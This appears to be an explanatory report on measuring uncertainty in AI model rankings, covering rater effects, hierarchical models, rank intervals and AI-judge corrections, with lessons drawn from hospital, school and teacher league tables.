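Studies that ignore who cast each vote can badly understate their uncertainty. *WorldJen* (2026) ranks six video generators from 2,696 votes by seven people, three of whom cast 61% of the votes. It computes its intervals by resampling the votes at random 1,000 times, as if each vote were independent. Each pair of generators has about 180 votes, so this method puts the standard error of a win rate at about 3.7 percentage points. If tastes varied as much as in the earlier example of three raters and 500 prompts, the true standard error would be about 7 points.

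Google's evaluation of LearnLM, a version of its Gemini model adapted for tutoring, did account for repeated judgments by adjusting for each participant and each scenario (*LearnLM*, 2024). Experienced tutors played students in 49 scenarios, talking first to one AI tutor and then to another. More than 200 other experts compared the conversations on a seven-point scale, with about three experts for each pair. The analysis estimated an average preference for LearnLM of 31% over GPT-4o, 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

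The rater adjustment matters more when each rater makes more comparisons. Each expert made roughly five comparisons per rival model. If raters' tastes account for 8% of the variance, as in the earlier example, allowing for them widens the interval by about 14%. In a smaller study of medical teaching, nine physicians made nearly 50 comparisons each, and the same allowance would more than double the interval's width.

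The largest of these fits to human votes adjusts for groups of people instead of individuals. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected 119,890 judgments on 28 models from 23,404 people in the US and UK. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a term for ties and adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the groups to match census data. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Rankings varied most with age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

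Pooling was useful here because each of the 22 groups supplied only about 130 to 190 comparisons per model. Fitting each group separately would have given margins of error of 50 to 60 points on Arena's scale. Leaving individual raters out of the model probably did little harm, because each comparison produced five judgments, so the average person made barely more than one comparison. A study that uses each rater only once has less need to adjust for differences between raters. The three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits study participants, so they have an interest in showing that representative samples matter.

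Raters can differ in care as well as taste. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds a quality parameter for each rater to a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model. This is a sensible way to reduce the influence of raters who click at random, but it may also give a low score to a careful rater with unusual tastes.

### Thin topics and uneven tests

In *Low Rank for Rank*, Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) pool topics by assuming that a few underlying abilities, such as reasoning or following instructions, explain most of the differences between models, and that the importance of each ability varies by topic. They don't assume that the adjustments follow a bell curve. A model's score on a topic is the sum of its abilities, each multiplied by the topic's weight for that ability. Ranking 30 models separately on ten topics requires estimating 290 score differences, while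 a model with two shared abilities requires estimating only 74 numbers.

The researchers compared this method with a separate Bradley–Terry fit for each topic, using Arena votes on 30 leading models across ten topics. They report that sharing information across topics identified the top models substantially better when votes were scarce and gave much narrower rank intervals. However, the method will probably underrate specialists because it relies on shared abilities. If a model is exceptionally good at tax law for reasons unrelated to its other abilities, the method will treat much of that strength as noise until many votes confirm it.

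Automated tests have the same problem when some tasks have far fewer questions than others. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses a beta-binomial model, in which each AI model's success rates on different tasks come from one Beta distribution. In its simulated example, three tasks have 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions, and model B is slightly better than model A. A answers half the questions in each task correctly. B does the same on the two large tasks but gets 115 of 200 right on the small one. Resampling the questions gave an interval of −5.9 to +1.0 percentage points for A's average minus B's, which includes zero and so doesn't settle which model is better. The hierarchical model gave an interval of −2.1 to −0.3, which correctly favours B.

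The priors produced this apparent gain. They put A's success rate at about 50% and B's at about 52.5%, each with the weight of 4,000 questions per task. Before either model had answered a question, these priors implied that B was better by 1.1 to 3.9 points. Swapping the two priors would put A ahead by about 1 point on the same answers, again with an interval that excludes zero. The example shows how a hierarchical model can use good prior knowledge, but not that pooling finds the better model when nobody knows which one that is. Longjohn and colleagues used much looser priors for their real test, on image tasks.

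### The UK AI Security Institute's framework

The UK AI Security Institute has published free software for fitting hierarchical models. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where they consider t-tests and ordinary standard errors unreliable. Their examples use automated benchmarks instead of human votes, but raters could replace the question groups in the model.

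In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its success rate at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A simple average over all the questions would be 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two rates. The second example compared Claude with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. With this much data, the choice of method hardly affected the conclusions, and the hierarchical model found the same two differences as ordinary t-tests.

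A third example used ten attempts per task on GAIA, a test of AI agents. Most tasks produced either all successes or all failures, and a model that gave each task its own success rate fitted better than one that didn't. A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared four methods on GAIA. The hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling whole groups of observations. However, a strong prior also makes estimates stable, even when they are wrong.

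Luettgau and colleagues describe the priors in the first example as mildly informative, but they are stronger than that, because they assume that success rates in different domains typically differ by only a few percentage points. The thousands of questions in that example easily outweighed the assumption. If each domain had only 20 questions, and Claude got 17 right in one and 9 in the other, the same prior would shrink the estimated gap from 40 percentage points to about 2, so these settings are unsuitable for a small study. Luettgau and colleagues answer the usual complaint that priors are subjective by saying that theirs are stated openly, so others can criticise them. That is a fair defence, and they also recommend checking what a prior implies before using it.

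They also treat two models as equivalent if one credible interval lies entirely inside the other, which is risky with small samples. Two models tested on ten questions each might both have intervals running from 25% to 75%, which shows only that the test was small. Equivalence testing, which the guidelines for AI trials suggest, avoids this problem.

### Three raters and a prior

With a small panel of raters, the conclusion can depend on the prior. Suppose three raters each judge so many prompts that chance hardly affects their individual results, and they prefer model A 50%, 55% and 60% of the time. The table shows the 95% interval for A's win rate among all possible raters under different priors for how much tastes vary. Each prior is half of a bell curve, starting at zero, with a larger scale when the analyst expects more variation.

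| Scale of the prior for the rater spread | Interval for A's win rate |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 51% to 59% |
| 5 percentage points | 48% to 62% |
| 20 percentage points | 41% to 69% |

A developer could announce that A is better only with the first prior, even though the ratings are the same for all three. The standard frequentist interval, which treats the three percentages as three observations, runs from 43% to 67%.

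The best basis for a prior on how much raters vary is a larger panel that has done similar work. If 100 earlier raters varied by 14 percentage points on comparable prompts, that figure is much better evidence than the three new percentages. Without such a panel, the analyst should show the three percentages and the result under several priors.

### The case for simpler methods

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) takes the opposite approach for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. It introduces evalstats, a program that automatically chooses among mostly standard frequentist methods. Arawjo's main reason is that anyone can check by simulation whether a frequentist interval has its stated accuracy, whatever the true value is. A Bayesian interval has its stated accuracy on average if the true values follow the prior, which is harder to check. Arawjo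 adds that hierarchical regressions are hard to fit to small samples and that researchers are more likely to use methods they already know.

The simulations support some of this. For paired pass-or-fail results, the frequentist Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case accuracy than a Bayesian alternative and ran much faster. Resampling methods were overconfident almost everywhere. One demonstration compared eight prompts for an AI system on 20 test items, with an interval for the difference between each of the 28 pairs of prompts. With resampling, at least one interval missed the true difference about 90% of the time, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. With evalstats, this happened 0.6% of the time. The tradeoff was that evalstats could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples with 20 items, compared with 97% with 80 items.

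Arawjo also makes concessions. The program uses a Bayesian interval for scores on short scales, such as 1 to 5, because that interval did best in the simulations. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. If each participant counts as one item, that excludes many of the expert trials behind release decisions.

The two sides haven't tested each other's best methods. Luettgau and colleagues compare hierarchical models with t-tests and plain standard errors, which Arawjo also considers poor choices for small samples. Arawjo doesn't list a hierarchical model among the candidates for the simulations, and most of those simulations concern a single set of items, where there is little to pool. In the AI 800-3 report, NIST, the US standards institute, compared hierarchical regressions with simpler methods. NIST found that well-specified regressions gave similar accuracy estimates and measured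 uncertainty more efficiently, but relied on more assumptions, some of which the analyst can check.

A hierarchical model suits data from dozens of topics or raters with a few votes each, because there are enough groups to estimate how much to pool. If one panel compares two AI models, averaging each person's ratings and calculating an ordinary confidence interval from those averages is simpler and usually works almost as well.

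### What no model can repair

Outsiders often can't fit a model that adjusts for individual raters. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data it uses don't identify voters, and that one person may have cast several votes. Arena has published a count of its early voters, so it evidently could tell them apart. Publishing a random code for each voter would let outsiders check how far the published margins understate the uncertainty, though Arena would have to make sure that linking a person's prompts didn't reveal who they were.

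Census weighting corrects only for groups that the researchers measured and recruited. If people over 55 make up 20% of a panel but 40% of the public, and they prefer model A 40% of the time while everyone else prefers it 60% of the time, weighting lowers A's win rate from 56% to 52%. The new figure is right only if older panelists share the preferences of older people in general. Older people who sign up for paid online studies may well be more comfortable with technology than others their age, and weighting by age would not reveal this difference.

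A hierarchical model also can't recover information that is missing from the answers. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the answers were ties, compared with 10% when they asked for an overall winner. The models may have been about equally safe, but participants also chose their own topics, and most ordinary conversations give a model little chance to behave dangerously. The researchers recommend using scenarios that bring out such differences, such as having people ask for advice when the stakes are high.

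## How can a ranking show what it does not know?

A ranking can show its uncertainty by giving each model a range of possible ranks instead of just one. Statisticians can calculate these intervals so that they contain the true ranks in at least 95% of samples. The intervals for the best AI models often overlap so much that those models have no clear order.

### Arena's rank spread

Arena prints a rank spread beside each model's raw rank, which is its place in the order of scores. It calculates the two ends of the spread from all the models' confidence intervals:

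best rank = 1 + number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval

A model's best rank is the rank it would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom of its own. Its worst rank is the rank it would have in the reverse case.

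Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when their score intervals don't. Suppose A has 1,500 points with a margin of 5, B has 1,490 with a margin of 10, and C has 1,480 with a margin of 5. A's interval starts at 1,495 and C's ends at 1,485, so A is ahead of C. But B's interval overlaps both, so B could be above or below either of them. This gives A a rank spread of 1 to 2 and C a spread of 2 to 3, and Arena treats them as tied because both spreads include second place.

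One model may be significantly better than another even when their score intervals overlap. For example, scores of 1,450 and 1,464, each with a margin of 8, have intervals of 1,442 to 1,458 and 1,456 to 1,472, which overlap by 2 points. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3 points. This is less than the sum of the two margins, 16, because large errors in opposite directions seldom happen together. The 14-point gap exceeds that 11.3-point margin, and two equally good models would score at least that far apart only about 1.5% of the time.

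The overlap test makes the rank spread too cautious about a single pair of models, but not cautious enough about a long leaderboard. Two equally good models with these margins would show a gap of at least 16 points only 0.6% of the time. But ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair shows such a gap is about 15%.

### Building a rank interval

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement*, developed a sounder method. Mogstad and colleagues start from the differences between scores, because only the signs of those differences determine a rank. The method has four steps:

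1. Calculate the score difference for each pair of models, and its standard error.
2. Find how many standard errors wide the intervals must be for all of them to contain the true differences in 95% of samples.
3. For each model, count the rivals that are certainly better and those that are certainly worse, meaning that the whole interval for the difference lies on one side of zero.
4. Start the rank interval at one plus the number of better rivals, and end it at the total number of models minus the number of worse ones.

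The second step usually takes a simulation. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), a guide to free software for the method, describes drawing many sets of random errors, recording the largest standardised difference in each set, and taking the value that 95% of these largest differences stay below.

The required width depends on how many comparisons have to be right. An interval for one model's rank involves only that model's comparisons with its rivals, while joint intervals for all the ranks involve every pair. If every score has a margin of 8 points and the errors are independent, two models have to be about this far apart:

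| Models compared | Gap needed, one model's rank | Gap needed, all ranks jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 points | 11 points |
| 5 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 16 | 18 |
| 20 | 17 | 20 |

The next table applies the method to five models with these margins. The unrounded bars are 14.1 points for a single rank and 15.7 for all five.

| Model | Score | Interval for this rank alone | Joint interval |
|---|---|---|---|
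| A | 1,485 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1,470 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1,464 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| D | 1,450 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| E | 1,430 | 5 | 5 |

C and D have the same scores as the pair in the earlier example. Their 14-point gap is significant for someone who planned to compare only those two, but not for someone who compares all five.

A's developer, who chose to ask about A's rank before seeing any scores, can say that A is first. A journalist who writes about whichever model leads has picked A because of its score, and should use the joint interval, which does not rule out that B is better. Mogstad and colleagues also describe a stepwise version that settles the obvious comparisons first and can then use a lower threshold for the rest, so actual intervals may be somewhat narrower than these.

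The same approach can list every model that might be among the best few. In an example with five American localities ranked by income mobility, Mogstad and colleagues found that only one could be first but four could be in the top two.

These calculations assume that errors follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for very small panels. Chetverikov and colleagues describe an exact method for polls in which each person picks one option. Suppose 20 raters each name the best of four models, and the votes split 10, 5, 3 and 2. Twelve raters chose either the first or the last model, and 10 of them chose the first. If the two models were equally popular, chance would produce a split at least that favourable to the first 1.9% of the time. The leader's rank involves six such tests (three rivals, in both directions), so the probability would have to be below 0.8% to separate the two models. The leader's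 rank interval therefore still runs from 1 to 4, even though half the raters chose it.

Mogstad and colleagues proved that rank intervals made by resampling the votes can fail when more than two models are nearly tied. This method, which may seem simpler, resamples the votes many times, ranks the models each time and reports the middle 95% of each model's ranks. If ten models are exactly equal, all share first place, but one that scored badly in the original votes will rarely come first in a resample. In simulations reported in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), the resampling intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time without ties and only 66% of the time with them.

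### Human votes on different kinds of prompt

Rank intervals calculated in 2026 from people's votes rarely identified a single best model. In March, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) used an Arena dataset of about 140,000 votes to rank ten models in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which each AI model's strength depends on the kind of prompt, and calculated a separate interval for each AI model's rank in each of ten categories.

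In nine of the categories, between two and eight of the ten models could have been first. Problem solving had eight such models, including Amazon's Nova Pro, which ranked eighth by score. Only the category for prompts tagged "specificity" had a single candidate, Grok-4, whose interval contained only first place. Even that result needs some caution, because up to about five of the 100 intervals would miss the true rank even if the method worked perfectly.

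Avelar Menendez and colleagues also used a dataset of about 55,000 votes to calculate joint intervals for five older models at different prompt lengths. On prompts of 14 to 88 tokens (words or pieces of words), two versions of GPT-4 were clearly first and second. From 240 tokens, even first place was uncertain, and beyond 1,127 tokens every model's interval ran from first to fifth. The analysis assumes that a model's strength changes in a straight line with prompt length, so a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimate for long prompts. The researchers suggest choosing a model by cost or speed when the ranking is this uninformative.

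### What counts as one observation

How many models a ranking can separate also depends on what the analyst treats as an independent observation. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, July 2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each model answered 100 questions per subject, with 100 wordings of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 answers per model.

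When Neuhof and Benjamini treated every answer as independent, each of the 15 models had its own rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, the scores stayed the same but the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The first analysis describes performance on this exam, and the second is a better guide to performance on new subjects.

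No people voted in that study, but the same choice arises with human votes when a few people cast most of them.

Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest ignoring differences too small to matter, such as 2 percentage points of accuracy, by testing whether the gap between two models exceeds that margin instead of zero. With enough data, almost any two models will show a statistically significant difference, so the margin becomes more useful as a leaderboard grows.

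Their June paper on leaderboards predicts a range for a model's rank on an untested task. The method calculates a rank interval for each known task, sorts the lower ends and the upper ends separately, and cuts off the extremes. For each of 44 prediction programs tested on 51 datasets, the final interval ran from the 13th-smallest lower end to the 39th-smallest upper end. With those settings, Neuhof and Benjamini can guarantee only that the interval contains a program's rank on a new task at least 45% of the time. Such intervals would stay wide even if each program's average were known exactly, because the ranks themselves vary between tasks. They are useful for judging how consistent a model is, but they are not suited to telling the leading models apart. The study also used no human votes.

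### Intervals that survive repeated looks

Checking results repeatedly also raises the risk of false claims from rank intervals. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, September 2026) reports a simulation of six equally accurate models whose ranks were checked 200 times as answers to 2,000 questions came in. Ordinary joint rank intervals made at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the statistical test used to build them. Intervals designed for repeated checks did so in 1.6% of runs.

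Their method works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each question, stakes a fixed share of the money on model A scoring higher than model B. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however many questions are asked. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that A is better, and anyone can check the total after every question.

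To rank many models, the method starts with every possible order, including ties. It discards an order once the bets against it have grown to an average of $20, and reports only what all the remaining orders have in common.

This protection requires more questions. Khosravi and Huo average the money held by several gamblers, who stake between 3% and 50% of it. If A got every question right where the two models differed, the average would reach $20 after eleven such questions. An ordinary one-sided test, planned in advance and done once, would need five.

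Khosravi and Huo then followed the twenty highest-scoring of 395 models through six automated benchmarks, without human votes. Halfway through MMLU, the method had settled half of the pairs, but at the same point in ARC-Challenge it had settled almost none. By the end it had settled between 82% and 99% of the pairs, depending on the benchmark. Those results apply only to the fixed set of questions in each benchmark, so the order might not hold on new ones.

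The method needs every model to answer the same questions, so it can't handle Arena's votes, in which each person compares two models. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026) presents SERPANT, a method for such votes that can also use the results so far to choose which pair to compare next. According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT corrects for the number of pairs by requiring stronger evidence for each one. With ten models, a gambler's dollar would have to grow to $1,800 instead of $20.

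### Adding an AI judge to scarce votes

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model's rank interval ran from 1 to 29 on an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's math board. The top five models' intervals contained 27 ranks on average, so the votes had not separated any of them.

Their November paper proposes to narrow such intervals with an AI judge, a method they call PP-Rank. The judge predicts people's preferences on a large number of prompts, and the real votes correct its bias. For a single pair of models, the simplest version is

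estimated win rate = judge's average prediction + average of (human vote − judge's prediction).

The first average covers prompts that nobody has voted on, and the second covers those with votes. If the judge predicts A will win 60% of the time, but overstates A's share by 5 percentage points on prompts with votes, the estimate is 55%. The full method gives the judge less weight when its predictions are poor. It also gives more weight to votes on pairs the site rarely shows, because sites choose pairs partly based on earlier votes.

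Sargent and colleagues ran simulated contests between ten models, with 10,000 votes and another 30,000 prompts that only the judge assessed. With randomly chosen pairs and no judge, the rank intervals correctly singled out the best model in 38% of trials. Concentrating votes on models that might still be first raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%.

A reward model rather than people supplied the "human" preferences in these contests, and the judge combined the scores of ten other AI models. AI models may agree with each other more than they agree with people, so the gain from real votes could be smaller. The correction matters either way, because intervals based on the judge alone almost never contained all the true score differences.

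### When the top ten have no order

Rank intervals can leave much of a leaderboard unordered, which frustrates readers but is often correct. On Arena's main text board in late November 2026, the models in fifth to tenth place were within 6 points of each other. If every leading model had a margin of error of 5 points, two models chosen in advance would have to be 7 points apart to differ significantly. In a joint ranking of fifteen models, the gap would have to be 12 points.

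More votes would settle these places very slowly. Six models spread evenly over 6 points are 1.2 points apart. To separate neighbours in a joint ranking of fifteen, the margins of error would have to shrink to about half a point, which would take nearly two million votes per model. The whole board has nine million. Few people would benefit from knowing the order, because a model that leads another by 1.2 points wins 50.2% of votes against it.

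Readers still want a winner, and Arena's raw rank gives them one because no two models can share a rank. That winner is a reasonable best guess. Someone who has to choose today loses little by picking the leader of a near-tie, even if the other model is better. But the raw rank looks equally definite whether the lead is one point or fifty.

As a compromise, Khosravi and Huo group models into tiers. A model is in the first tier if no other model is certainly better. Every other model goes one tier below the lowest-placed model that is certainly better than it. In the five-model example, the joint intervals put A and B in the first tier, C and D in the second and E in the third. With 95% confidence, every model in the second tier truly ranks second or worse, and every model in the third ranks third or worse.

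The boundaries between tiers can mislead, though. B is a tier above C, but it leads by only 6 points and might be worse. They are in different tiers because A is certainly better than C but might not be better than B. Any division into groups has this problem when A and C can be distinguished from each other but B can't be distinguished from either.

A new model with very few votes also lands in the first tier, because there isn't yet enough evidence that any other model is better. A site that publishes tiers should therefore list such models separately until they have enough votes, or readers will assume they are among the best.

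### What each use of a ranking needs

A single list can't serve everyone who consults it, because people use rankings to make different decisions.

| Use | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| Checking one model chosen in advance | An interval for that model's rank |
| Reporting which model leads | Joint intervals, with first place as the leader's only possible rank |
| Choosing a model to buy | The models that could be best on similar prompts, then their price and speed |
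| Describing the whole field | Joint intervals, or tiers with a warning about their boundaries |
| Following a live leaderboard | Intervals that stay valid at every look |
| Avoiding the worst models | Every model that could be among the worst few |

The last use is the closest to a safety decision. If an organisation wants to keep the two least safe of ten models away from its customers, and the ratings can't separate the bottom five, it should exclude all five or test them further. Excluding only the two lowest-scoring models could leave a less safe one in use. Even a ranking with no uncertainty would not show whether the safest model is safe enough.

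## What have hospital, school and sports rankings learned about small numbers?

Rankings of hospitals, schools and players deal with small numbers by withholding results based on too few cases, reporting broad categories instead of ranks, or ranking newcomers low until they have played enough. These rules are good at preventing false alarms and lucky winners, but worse at exposing a bad hospital that treats few patients. An AI model that few experts have tested poses much the same problem.

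### Why Medicare calls most hospitals average

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, publishes each hospital's death rate for heart attacks and several other conditions. In 2006, the median hospital had only 15 Medicare heart attack patients, according to *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Medicare agency. A hospital with two such patients can only have a death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, although its true rate almost certainly lies between 5% and 25%.

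Medicare therefore uses a hierarchical model, which adjusts for how ill the patients were and shrinks each hospital's result towards the national average. Among the 68 Swedish hospitals studied in *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)*, death rates after a heart attack ranged from 3.5% to 17.3% in the raw data and from 6.3% to 12.2% after shrinkage.

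Medicare calls a hospital better or worse than the national rate only if the hospital's whole 95% interval lies on one side of that rate. Otherwise the hospital is "no different". Below a minimum count it gets no rating at all, although Medicare still uses its data to fit the model. The Quality Reporting Center's *Public Reporting Preview Help Guide* (2026) gives these minimums:

| Measure | Minimum |
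|---|---|
| Deaths or readmissions within 30 days | 25 cases |
| Extra days in acute care after a heart attack | 50 cases |
| Star ratings from patient surveys | 100 completed surveys |
| Infections, compared with the predicted number | 1 predicted infection |

Medicare's infection rule is the most useful one for AI safety tests because it depends on the expected number of bad events rather than the number of patients. If earlier models gave dangerous help in 1% of expert tests, the expected number of failures in 20 tests of a new model would be 0.2. That would be too few to publish a comparison under the rule.

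Even 25 cases are often too few to identify a hospital with a high death rate. If the national rate is 15% and a hospital's true rate is 30%, its raw rate over 25 cases will differ significantly from the national rate, at the 95% level, only about half the time. Shrinkage makes this rarer. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) applied a version of Medicare's model to heart attacks and classified 4,333 of 4,396 hospitals as average.

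That result protects hospitals from false accusations, but "no different" can describe either a large hospital with an average record or a small one with too few cases to judge. A safety report that used such a label would need to distinguish between these cases. In the earlier example, two failures in 20 tests are statistically "no different" from a promised limit of 5%, but the true failure rate could be as high as 28%.

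### The dispute over low-volume hospitals

Shrinking a hospital's estimated death rate towards the average for all hospitals is a mistake if small hospitals are usually worse. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, examined 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that Medicare's model underestimated death rates at hospitals with few cases. Adding the number of heart attack patients each hospital treated to the model significantly improved its predictions.

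Silber and Rosenbaum later worked with George on a way to detect this error. A hospital with five patients is too small for its prediction to be checked alone, so the method adds up the predictions for all the small hospitals and compares the total with the number of deaths. George and colleagues fitted their models to two years of data and tested them on the next six months. Medicare's model failed the group check, and models that included volume did much better.

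Medicare's model rated all 1,116 hospitals in the lowest quarter by volume as average. The fullest revised model, which also used staffing and the ability to perform heart procedures, rated 906 of them as having high mortality. In the busiest quarter, the number rated as having high mortality fell from 20 to 4.

Ash and colleagues had defended shrinkage in their report two years after Silber's study, but they did not insist on a single national target. They called it a top priority to test targets that depend on a hospital's characteristics. They were more cautious about volume, which they neither endorsed nor rejected, for several reasons:

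- A good small hospital would be unfairly marked down for resembling bad ones.
- A hospital may have few patients because poor results drove them away, so volume can be a consequence of quality as well as a cause.
- Small hospitals may look worse because the model adjusts less well for how ill their patients are.

They suggested using volume from an earlier period and saw a strong case for using the number of beds. They also pointed out that Medicare had asked how each hospital performed with its own patients, whereas a patient wants to know where to go. Volume can improve the patient's prediction even if grading a hospital on it seems unfair. George and colleagues accepted the first objection, acknowledging that a good small hospital may be unable to overcome its peers' poor results. They recommended publishing the uncertainty and looking for other characteristics that identify good small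 hospitals.

*Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2020) tested volume-based targets on 115,084 heart valve operations at 1,166 hospitals. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that as many patients died as expected, given how ill they were.

| Cases at the hospital | Actual deaths / expected | Median ratio, standard shrinkage | Star ratings that changed with the new target |
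|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 | 29% |
| 25 to 49 | 1.37 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 50 to 124 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 10% |

Medicare's 25-case minimum hides the worst errors in hospital death rates but does not correct the rest. Glance and colleagues concluded that the standard method does not distort star ratings above that minimum, which is fair as a statement about stars. But hospitals with 25 to 49 cases had 37% more deaths than expected as a group, and standard shrinkage made the typical one look slightly better than average.

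Low volume doesn't predict bad results for every condition, so a volume target that works for one condition can be wrong for another. In England, *Do small hospitals have lower quality?* found that small hospitals had higher death rates for heart attacks but not overall. *The volume–outcome relationship for hip fractures* combined eight studies and found no significant link between volume and deaths in hospital.

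On an AI leaderboard, shrinking scores towards the average of all models would repeat Medicare's error in the opposite direction. It would underrate models with few votes, which are usually new and better than average. Arena could run George and colleagues' check by shrinking each new model's score at 1,000 votes, then comparing the average of those scores with the same models' average on later votes. If the shrunken scores were 10 points lower on average, the average used as the target would be too low. If they were higher, one explanation would be that developers had submitted the luckiest of many private versions.

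### More patients or more years

The simplest remedy for a small sample is to wait for more data, but the hospital may change in the meantime. Medicare has used three years of data for most of its death rates. Under a rule announced on 31 July 2026, it will use two years and add patients from Medicare Advantage, the private version of the program, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026). Medicare Advantage now covers more than half of all beneficiaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS finalizes 2.3% hospital pay bump, mandatory joint replacement model*. The data will be more recent, and if adding these patients doubles the number per year, two years will provide a third more data than three years did.

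A minimum count is easier to enforce for AI models than for hospitals. A hospital can't add heart attack patients to enlarge its sample, but a model can answer another thousand prompts in an afternoon, so a small sample usually reflects a limit on raters, money or patience. Enforcement also needs to be easier for AI models, because a model may lose its place at the top within weeks.

Hospital rankings are open to dispute about how ill each hospital's patients were. George and colleagues recommended estimating what each hospital's death rate would be if it treated every patient in the dataset. AI evaluators don't need such an estimate and can avoid much of this dispute, because they can give every model the same prompts.

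### Schools and teachers

England began publishing tables of school exam results in the early 1990s. In a 1996 paper on league tables, Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter showed that even when scores were adjusted for pupils' earlier results, the uncertainty was too large to tell most pairs of schools apart. They drew an interval around each school's score so that readers could compare any two schools by eye.

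Ordinary 95% intervals are too wide for comparing two scores by overlap, for the same reason that Arena's overlap test is too cautious about a single pair of models. If both scores have standard error s, a difference is significant once it reaches 1.96 × 1.41s, or 2.77s. Intervals that extend half that distance, 1.39s, on either side of each score stop overlapping exactly when the difference becomes significant. For the earlier pair of AI models, with scores of 1,450 and 1,464 and margins of 8 points, the shorter intervals run from 1,444 to 1,456 and from 1,458 to 1,470. They don't overlap, which is correct for two models chosen in advance but not for a reader who scans a whole leaderboard for gaps.

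Even with better intervals, school league tables remained controversial. Goldstein and Leckie (2008), in *School League Tables*, argued that the tables were unfit for helping parents choose a school and should no longer be published. One difficulty is that the latest exam results describe pupils who enrolled years ago, while a parent needs to know how the school will do years from now. Foley and Goldstein (2012), in *Measuring success*, found a lack of good evidence about league tables and recommended prominent "health warnings". A leaderboard could show visitors the same page with and without such a warning to test whether it changes how they read the ranking.

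Teacher rankings can also be unstable, because a teacher may have only one class a year. In a 2009 study of Florida teachers, Daniel McCaffrey, Tim Sass and colleagues found that the correlation between teachers' scores in consecutive years was 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.2, 28% of the teachers in the bottom fifth one year will be there again the next. With a correlation of 0.5, 44% will be, compared with 20% by chance.

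Averaging several years of teachers' scores makes them more stable. If scores from any two single years have a correlation of 0.4 and teachers' real abilities don't change, two separate three-year averages would have a correlation of 0.67. Yet Peter Schochet and Hanley Chiang calculated in 2010 that typical systems would still make errors about 25% of the time with three years of data, compared with 35% with one year. These errors include flagging average teachers as unusual and missing those who really are.

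An AI model with fixed weights doesn't have good and bad years, so the same kind of check is more informative. Arena could randomly split each model's raters into two halves, score the model from each half, and see how well the two sets of scores agree across the leading models. Splitting the raters instead of the votes would reveal the error caused by a few people with strong tastes.

### Funnel plots

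Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, called institutional ranks "extremely unreliable statistical summaries of performance" and warned that small institutions may receive undeserved blame or credit. Spiegelhalter later promoted funnel plots, which show each institution's result without ranking it. The horizontal axis gives the number of cases and the vertical axis gives the rate. A level line marks the target rate p, and curves on either side mark

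p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for the inner pair of curves and 3.09 for the outer pair. The curves are far apart on the left, where n is small, and come together on the right like a funnel. With a target of 15%, they lie at about these rates:

| Cases | Inner limits (95%) | Outer limits (99.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1% to 29% | 0% to 37% |
| 100 | 8% to 22% | 4% to 26% |
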